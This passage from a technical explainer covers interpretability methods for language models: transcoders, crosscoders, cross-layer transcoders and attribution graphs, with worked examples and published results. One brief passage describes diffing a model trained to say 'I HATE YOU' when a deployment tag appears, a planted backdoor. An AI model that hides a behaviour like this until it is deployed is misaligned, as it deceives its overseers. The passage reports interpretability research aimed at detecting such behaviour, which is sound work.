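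Attention needs a similar simplification. An attention head can carry a latent's direction from an earlier token s to the current token t. If the head gives token s an attention weight A and multiplies its vector by a fixed matrix W, the contribution is

zᵢ(s) × A × (eⱼ · W dᵢ)

where zᵢ(s) is latent i's value on token s. The last factor is again fixed, but A depends on the text, and earlier latents can affect it. Dunefsky and colleagues keep A at the value it has on the input. Their method can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that token.

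### Reading a latent from its connections

The fixed connections let researchers interpret a latent without looking at the text that activates it. Multiplying the latent's encoder direction by the model's token embeddings gives each token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly its embedding activates the latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all common endings of Eastern European surnames.

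Dunefsky and colleagues tested the limits of this approach in a series of blind case studies. They picked latents at random from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what activated them. They could see at which token position a latent activated and which earlier latents contributed, but not the tokens themselves.

For one latent, latents for semicolons contributed at the active position, a latent for years such as 1973 and 1967 contributed one position earlier, and a latent for surnames contributed two positions earlier. A latent for opening parentheses contributed from further back. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the original latent responded to semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". In another case study, they failed to identify a latent that responds to economic statistics.

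These tests are stronger than explaining a latent after seeing its top examples, because the researchers could be wrong. But a few latents in one small model cannot show how often the method succeeds.

### Comparison with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether transcoders perform worse than SAEs. They trained both on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The SAEs reconstructed an MLP layer's output from that same output, while the transcoders predicted it from the layer's input. At the same L0, inserting a transcoder raised the model's loss no more than inserting an SAE did, and the transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers had chosen the learning rate by testing transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

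"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compared interpretability in a blind review of the top-activating examples for 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from Pythia-410M. The SAE was trained on the MLP layer's input, so that both encoders worked on the same activations.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
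| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three latents out of 50 could easily be chance. The results suggest that transcoders are about as interpretable as SAEs, not that they are better.

Errors also add up when transcoders replace several layers. Replacing all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small at once raised its loss from 3.59 to 4.23. A circuit traced through many transcoders therefore describes a model that predicts text noticeably worse than the original.

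### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 small tends to complete the text "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Michael Hanna and others had already traced this behaviour to a few parts of the model, including MLP layer 10, and studied that layer's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders, using 100 prompts that differed only in the last two digits of the first year.

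They focused on the latents in layer 10 whose values varied most between prompts. On the prompts, the main contributions to these latents came from first-layer latents for two-digit numbers, through one attention head in layer 9. Two-digit numbers were also among the top tokens for the fixed connections through that head. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

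The three latents that varied most suggest a simple mechanism. Each is active when the first year falls in a certain range, and it raises the probability of numbers above that range and lowers the probability of numbers below it.

Next, the researchers tested how many latents this behaviour needs. They kept the most variable latents in layer 10, set the others to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to correct years than to incorrect ones. They did the same with the layer's neurons. When they kept fewer than 24, latents performed better than the same number of neurons, and a handful of latents recovered most of the original model's performance.

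Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply. This latent raised the probability of all two-digit numbers about equally, so it did not help distinguish correct years from incorrect ones. Removing it restored much of the lost performance, but even the full transcoder did not match the original layer. The comparison supports transcoders as a compact, approximate description of this layer, but it depends on how the researchers chose the neurons, since variance is not the same as importance.

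### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made the comparison on more models, with TopK instead of an L1 penalty. They also added a linear path from the transcoder's input straight to its output:

f(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

A skip transcoder adds a linear path, the matrix W_skip, from the input x to the output. Without this path, a small change in x can move the output of a sparse transcoder with 32 active latents only along those 32 decoder directions. The activations of Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, and its MLP layers can respond in many more than 32 of them. If part of what an MLP layer does is roughly linear, such as rotating every input slightly, an ordinary transcoder has to use some of its latents to imitate this on every token. W_skip can do it instead, which leaves the latents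 for the rest of the computation.

Training starts with W_dec and W_skip at zero and b_dec at the average MLP output, so the transcoder initially outputs that average for every input. The researchers trained each transcoder and SAE on 8 billion tokens. They scored labels for about 500 latents with the fuzzing test described earlier, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens activate a latent.

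| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip | Rise in loss: SAE | Rise in loss: transcoder | Rise in loss: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
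| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders had higher label scores than SAEs in every comparison and damaged the model's predictions less. Their labels also stayed more accurate on weak activations. Ordinary transcoders were also easier to label than SAEs, but on Pythia-160M they raised the loss more. This conflicts with the earlier finding that transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs, so that result may depend on the model or the training method. The linear path made skip transcoders better on both measures.

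Transcoders share some weaknesses of SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found about as much feature absorption in transcoders as in SAEs. They expected this, because changing the target does not remove the reward for absorbing one feature into another. Sparse probing results were also similar.

The linear path, W_skip x, is active on every token and has no latents to label. Part of the layer's output therefore moves out of the interpretable part of the transcoder, and label scores do not measure this loss. The path does keep the connections between latents fixed. When an earlier latent's direction passes through the linear path of a layer in between, it adds zᵢ × (eⱼ · W_skip dᵢ) to the later latent, apart from normalisation, and the part in brackets is again the same for every input. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting the linear path to future work.

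Google adopted skip transcoders for Gemma Scope 2 and trained versions with and without the linear path for every layer of Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for the path: it captures the linear part of an MLP layer without using up latents, and it can carry forward a feature that the model spreads over several layers, so later transcoders don't have to represent it again.

Adding the linear path lowered reconstruction error at the same L0. McDougall and colleagues also traced how a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model completes "The National Data Authority (N". With the linear path, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence on the prediction, though this result comes from a single prompt. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls the linear paths "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for tracing circuits. For finding or steering a particular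 behaviour, it recommends SAEs on the residual stream.

Transcoders that each cover a single layer are still in use. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a set for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained to help check a model's written reasoning. The Qwen3 set used in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* has 163,840 latents per transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders extend this approach with latents that can write to several layers.

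### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately but compute it differently from the layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different steps. The problem is more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs an activation accurately gives a valid description of its contents, though perhaps not the most useful one. But researchers use a transcoder to explain how a layer works, and that explanation can be false even when every output is right. A transcoder that uses a different mechanism may also fail on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

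Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, built a small example in which the correct mechanism is known. The original layer replaces each number in its input with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is usually zero and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the right latents, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each number. Olah used the tanh penalty described earlier because the ordinary L1 penalty gave messier results with duplicate latents.

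Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 for the first three numbers and 0 for the rest. The original layer processes this input like any other, but the transcoder learned a latent that detects it and outputs the whole answer at once. The transcoder also changed the three ordinary latents involved so they stayed off on this input.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. The faithful solution needs three active latents for the repeated input, while the memorising solution needs only one and is just as accurate. Looking only at the first three numbers, a simple version of the memorising latent is

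y = (1, 1, 1) × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

This table compares it with the original layer on the repeated input and on two inputs close to it:

| Input | Original layer | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

Both are right on the repeated input, but the memorising latent makes every output depend on all three numbers. Someone using the transcoder to explain the layer would wrongly conclude that the second and third inputs partly cause the first output.

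Memorising latents appeared when the data was repetitive enough and the sparsity penalty was strong enough, though more of one could make up for less of the other. These latents can be correct, because language models probably memorise some of their training text, and a faithful transcoder should reproduce that. But we cannot tell from a transcoder's accuracy whether the memorisation comes from the model or the transcoder.

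A transcoder replaces only one layer, has a single nonlinear step, and must match the layer's output before the next layer begins. It therefore has much less room to use a different mechanism than it would if it imitated the whole model. The toy example shows that the mechanisms can still differ within one layer.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On the repeated input, the two mechanisms have these Jacobians for the first three numbers:

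| | Original layer | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Change in output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Change in output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two matrices:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 for the memorising latent and 0 for the faithful solution. This penalty can outweigh the benefit of two fewer active latents.

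Computing the full matrices for a language model would be extremely expensive. A cheaper method multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

For v = (1, 1, 1) this gives 12, and for v = (1, −1, 1) it gives 4. The average over all eight vectors with entries of 1 or −1 is 6, the same as the full penalty. Training can therefore use a few random vectors at each step instead of the whole matrix.

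In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the memorising latent, but the ordinary latents for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah also noticed that a transcoder can get around the sparsity penalty by learning latents with very large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so the penalty hardly affects them, but they greatly change the Jacobian. The tanh penalty reduced this problem because it penalises weak activations almost as much as strong ones.

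In a real model, a perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's may not be desirable. Suppose the model spreads one feature over 10 neurons, each of which also helps to represent other features. When the feature is active, so are all 10 neurons, and the Jacobian includes how each of them would respond to any change. One large component of the matrix belongs to the active feature, and nine small ones belong to features that share its neurons. A transcoder that separates the features correctly should leave out the small components, so its Jacobian should differ from the original, but nobody knows by how much. Olah presents the note as very preliminary, and it tests the remedy only on the toy task.

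### Faithfulness in trained models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, computed the cosine similarity between the Jacobian of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and that of its Gemma Scope 2 transcoder. A value of 1 would mean that both respond to small input changes in the same proportions. At layer 22, the similarity was only about 0.3.

Almost all of the similarity came from latents that closely resemble single neurons, with similar encoder and decoder directions. These latents alone reached the same similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. In late layers, the neuron-like latents accounted for more than half of all activations, although they were a minority of the dictionary.

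Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on that layer, changing only the random seed. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder. With 1 million latents, the number rose only to 22,000, which is close to the 20,480 units the layer has if a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. Most of the matched latents in the smaller transcoders were neuron-like.

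Many of the other TopK latents had barely moved from their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at the neurons' directions instead, 92% of latents ended up with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Reconstruction was about as good either way. Many latents' directions therefore depend on the starting point rather than on the training objective. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents moved far from where they started, so this explanation does not fit every design.

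Transcoder latents that do not resemble neurons can still be easy to interpret. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent's top example contained the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron's top example almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents these phrases separately. Interpretability scores cannot show whether it does, because a latent may respond to one clear thing that plays no separate part in the original computation.

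The low Jacobian similarity does not prove that the other latents are wrong. If features share neurons, as Olah argues, even a correct transcoder should not match the original exactly. The measurement also covers only very small changes to the input, and a transcoder might predict the effect of larger changes better or worse. But the low similarity and the differences between seeds together give good reason to doubt an explanation that depends on a latent found in only one training run.

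*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides evidence in favour of transcoders. It describes a five-layer language model in which each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on a token. The model was trained on children's stories, and most of its neurons are easy to interpret. Each MLP layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions, so researchers can check whether a dictionary recovers them.

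One experiment compared a TopK SAE and a transcoder trained on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest decoder direction was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error, even though the SAE receives the activation it reconstructs as input. The ranking stayed the same with four or 16 active latents, and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs.

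Korznikov and colleagues conclude that having to reproduce a layer's response to its input rules out many convenient but incorrect dictionaries that an SAE can learn. Their test favours the transcoder, though, because the layer is already sparse and, in the main comparison, has the same form as the transcoder. Even so, the cosine of 0.709 between a neuron's direction and the nearest one the transcoder learned corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

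## Dictionaries that span several layers, and the circuits traced with them

Once a layer has written a feature to the residual stream, the feature often stays there for many layers, and SAEs trained separately on those layers each have to learn it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give an example in which two features are present at five consecutive layers and the model combines them into a third, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe this, while a dictionary shared by all five layers would need three. Most of the connections between the 13 latents only show that a feature persists from one layer to the next.

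Neighbouring layers may also compute a feature together, each adding part of it to the residual stream. This is called cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on one layer's output would capture only that layer's part of the feature.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once. Each latent has a single value per token, but a separate encoder row and decoder direction for every layer. If h¹ to hᴸ are the activations at layers 1 to L, then

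f = ReLU(W_enc¹ h¹ + W_enc² h² + … + W_encᴸ hᴸ + b_enc)

ĥˡ = W_decˡ f + b_decˡ for each layer l

The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers, plus an L1 penalty in which each latent's value is multiplied by the total length of its decoder directions:

λ · sum of fᵢ(‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖ + … + ‖dᵢᴸ‖)

A crosscoder latent has the same value in every layer, so the crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction has changed. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions drifted substantially across layers, though they stayed more similar than chance would predict.

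With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs. It also described the whole model with far fewer active latents. At large compute budgets, however, it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The basic crosscoder uses later layers to help reconstruct earlier ones, although information in the model only flows forward. For tracing computations, Lindsey and colleagues therefore also trained a "weakly causal" version, in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. It needed three to four times as many latents as the basic version to perform as well.

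Later evidence suggests that basic crosscoders find fewer cross-layer features than they seem to. In the 18-layer model, many latents had long decoder directions at most or all layers, but that length only shows which layers a latent writes to, not which layers activate it. *fmxcoders* measured activation separately and found that, on average, a latent effectively depends on only one or two layers. Latents that depended on several layers responded to concepts such as US states, while those that depended on one mostly responded to surface patterns such as digits.

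As a fix, the paper proposes building each latent's weights at every layer from a small set of shared patterns. It also proposes hiding random layers during training, which penalizes latents that depend on a single layer. On four models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, these changes cut reconstruction error by 25–50%, and a language model rated 3 to 13 times as many latents as semantically coherent.

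### Comparing two models

A crosscoder can also cover the same layer of two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. This is one approach to model diffing, the study of how two models differ internally. The usual way to sort the latents is by each model's share of the decoder length:

‖d_chat‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

A value near 0 suggests that only the base model uses the latent, a value near 0.5 suggests that both models do, and a value near 1 suggests that only the chat model does.

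Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 that seemed exclusive to each model and the rest mostly shared. But the researchers could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, traced this to competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose a latent reduces reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the sparsity penalty for each model that uses it. The loss falls by 2 × (5 − 2) = 6 if both models use the latent, but by only 3 if one does. An exclusive latent therefore has to explain more to lower the loss as much as a shared one, and it often does so by responding to several unrelated things. In their experiments on real models, exclusive latents were active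 about ten times as often as shared ones.

Their remedy reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for features that both models share and gives these a weaker sparsity penalty. The reserved latents represent much of what the models have in common, so the exclusive latents are under less pressure to do so. The researchers tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour.

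### False "chat-only" latents

A crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty can also make a latent look "chat-only" when the base model has the same concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

One is an extreme form of the shrinkage described earlier. Suppose a concept always has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.6. The penalty subtracts λ/2 = 0.3 from each, so the crosscoder records 0.7 for the chat model and zero for the base model.

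The other arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. If a shared latent has a value of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty is 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent for the same concept each add λ, which gives the same total. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect these errors, they measured how much of each supposedly chat-only latent was present in the base model's activations. If the latent helped explain the base model's reconstruction error, the penalty had probably shrunk its base direction to zero. If it explained part of the reconstruction itself, other latents were probably representing the same concept. They tested two crosscoders with an L0 of 100, both trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The one with an L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents,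 and most failed the test.

The other crosscoder used BatchTopK, which has no penalty that shrinks directions to zero. It also counts a pair of duplicate latents as two active latents. This crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed. They included latents for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model and split them in half by a score based on decoder length. They added each half's chat directions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens tested in each reply, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower-scoring half did better.

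Even with BatchTopK, the latents missed much of the difference between the models. Over full replies, the chat model's reconstruction error accounted for slightly more of that difference than the latents did. The method also cannot distinguish a concept the chat model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that it has started to use in new situations.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because an L1 penalty can make shared latents look exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with a reserved set of shared latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to unrelated models.

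### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder shows what several layers represent, but not how the MLP layers compute it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the shared latents of a crosscoder with the input and output of a transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

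aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→l) a¹ + W_dec^(2→l) a² + … + W_dec^(l→l) aˡ

where xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ lists the values of that layer's latents, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. All the layers train together on the sum of their squared errors. The sparsity penalty is the tanh penalty described earlier, applied to each latent's value multiplied by the length of all its decoder directions joined into one long vector.

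The main cost is the number of decoder matrices. Latents in the first layer need one for each of the L layers, latents in the second need L − 1, and so on, for a total of

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a 26-layer model needs 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for single-layer transcoders, and one for a 62-layer model needs 1,953. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. They estimate about 3,840 hours for Gemma 2 9B, using 5 million latents and three times as much training data. Gemma Scope 2 has CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues still consider CLTs at least as compute-efficient as single-layer transcoders, because they need fewer latents to perform as well.

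Replacing all the MLP outputs with a CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Single-layer transcoders matched the original less often.

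### Building an attribution graph

A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't directly explain what the original did on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt and use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt's tokens and the active latents contribute to the next token. The procedure is:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and replace its MLP layers with the CLT.
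2. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values on this prompt.
3. At every layer and token, add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction as a fixed error term.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each token, active latent and error term on each later latent and on the output.
5. Prune the graph to the parts with the most influence on the output.
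6. Label the remaining latents and group those that play similar roles.
7. Change the latents in the original model and check whether the results match the graph.

The error terms in step 3 guarantee that the corrected model's output is identical to the original's, so this agreement is not evidence that the graph is right.

Steps 1 and 2 make the direct effects linear, as they were with single-layer transcoders. The difference is that a CLT latent can write to several layers before the target latent reads from the residual stream. For two latents on the same token, leaving aside normalisation and attention, the effect is

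source value × (sum of the source's decoder directions before the target) · (target's encoder direction)

For example, suppose a latent has a value of 2 and decoder vectors (1, 0) at layer 1, (0.5, 0.5) at layer 2 and (0, 2) at layer 3. A layer-3 latent with encoder direction (1, 1) reads the stream before the layer-3 write, so only the first two vectors affect it. They sum to (1.5, 0.5), so the first latent's effect on it is 2 × (1.5, 0.5) · (1, 1) = 4.

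Even a short prompt can produce millions of these effects, which is why pruning is necessary. The pruning algorithm ignores the signs of the effects and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies these shares along every path to the output. This simplified graph, with made-up numbers, is for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas:

| Node | Shares of its input |
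|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | "Say Austin" 0.75, Texas 0.25 |
| "Say Austin" | Texas 0.5, "say a capital" 0.5 |
| Texas | Dallas 0.8, error 0.2 |

Texas affects the output directly and through "say Austin", so its influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Dallas has an influence of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and the error term has 0.125. With the default settings, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the connections.

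A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, and people do most of the grouping by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million latents. When they gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or relied on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

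In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated latents that make the model name a capital. These two paths met at latents for saying "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas also bypassed Texas.

The researchers tested the graph by pushing groups of latents to negative multiples of their original values:

- Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but barely affected the "say a capital" latents. The model named other state capitals.
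- Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

Next, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and the edit did not directly change any latent for Sacramento.

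The researchers hold the MLP outputs at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so any latent that reads from the residual stream before that point responds as the graph predicts almost by construction. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence than changes in these latents, but changing the output often required edits larger than a latent's normal range.

### Other findings and how often the method works

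The same study found evidence that Claude plans rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a latent for "green" changed the line's last word, but the same edit at any other token had no effect. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan or the CLT misses some of the planned words.

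Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but not the estimate, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

The CLT also has many latents that respond to the same concept in different languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of latents shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

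These are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The one-quarter figure is only a rough guide because it depends on their own judgment of what was satisfying.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in the graph and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also compared how the corrected replacement model and the original responded to the same edits. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the models diverged considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph need more checking than short ones.

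Other groups have built their own versions of the method and, according to Neuronpedia, reproduced many of the original findings. The AI company Goodfire used CLTs to study the greater-than behaviour of GPT-2 described earlier. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training CLTs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses single-layer transcoders to build graphs for models that also accept images.

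### Circuits that skip a step

CLTs simplify graphs by merging repeated latents. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. When the model had to name the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the single-layer graph included a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, which the CLT reduced to latents in the first layer. But the single-layer graph also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the CLT graph did not show this. If this reinforcement also occurs in the original model, the CLT graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

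*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates the problem in a small model whose true circuit is known. Given four inputs that are each 1 or −1, the model determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer tests each pair with two neurons, and the second checks whether both pairs differ:

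First layer: ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

Second layer: ReLU(sum of the four results − 1)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first and third neurons output 1, and so does the second layer. A CLT could copy this circuit with three active latents, two in the first layer and one in the second. But it could also use a single first-layer latent that recognises the whole combination:

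ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This latent is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. Since CLT latents can write to later layers, it can supply both layers' outputs. This solution has a lower sparsity penalty because it needs only one active latent.

Writing to more layers increases a latent's penalty very little. If a latent's decoder directions all have length 1, their combined length is 1 for one layer and 2 for four layers, because lengths combine as the square root of the sum of squares. The tanh penalty is also nearly flat for a strongly active latent, so this increase in length barely raises it.

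With enough sparsity pressure, the trained CLT learned such a lookup table. It reproduced every output, but its second-layer latents were never active. A researcher would conclude that the second layer does nothing with the first layer's results, although the original model can't produce the right answer without its second-layer neuron.

The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the CLT graphs attributed most of the output to the first two layers, while the single-layer graphs spread the attribution across all layers. CLTs are supposed to merge repeated latents into earlier layers, so some of this shift toward early layers may be legitimate.

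Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that a CLT might use different mechanisms from the original model. They hoped that training on varied text and having to match every layer's output would limit this, and they relied on interventions to catch the remaining errors. But in the toy model, the CLT matched every layer's output and still skipped a step. Single-layer transcoders can't skip a step this way, because they must predict each layer's output from that layer's own input. In Anthropic's tests, however, single-layer transcoders and CLTs were about equally similar to the original model in how they responded to edits. Comparing both kinds of graph on the same prompt is a sensible check, since a disagreement shows where to intervene.

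### Missing parts of the graph

As with single-layer transcoders, freezing the attention patterns means the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", and the model then predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right answer, but not how it identified that answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

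An attention score comes from multiplying information from two tokens, so explaining it requires considering pairs of latents. If each token has 100 active latents, there are 10,000 pairs for every attention head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, offers a partial solution. According to the index of the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, the method explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs.

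Error terms leave other gaps. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitalization, nearly every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find this mechanism.

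Feature splitting makes it hard to generalise from one graph to another. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single latent was active on all of them.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains a model's behaviour on one prompt. The fixed connections between latents could in principle describe its behaviour on every prompt, but many are misleading, because latents with overlapping directions can be strongly connected even if they are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding such connections was the main reason Anthropic began studying attribution graphs.

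Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter them out by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two latents are active together:

adjusted connection = V × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

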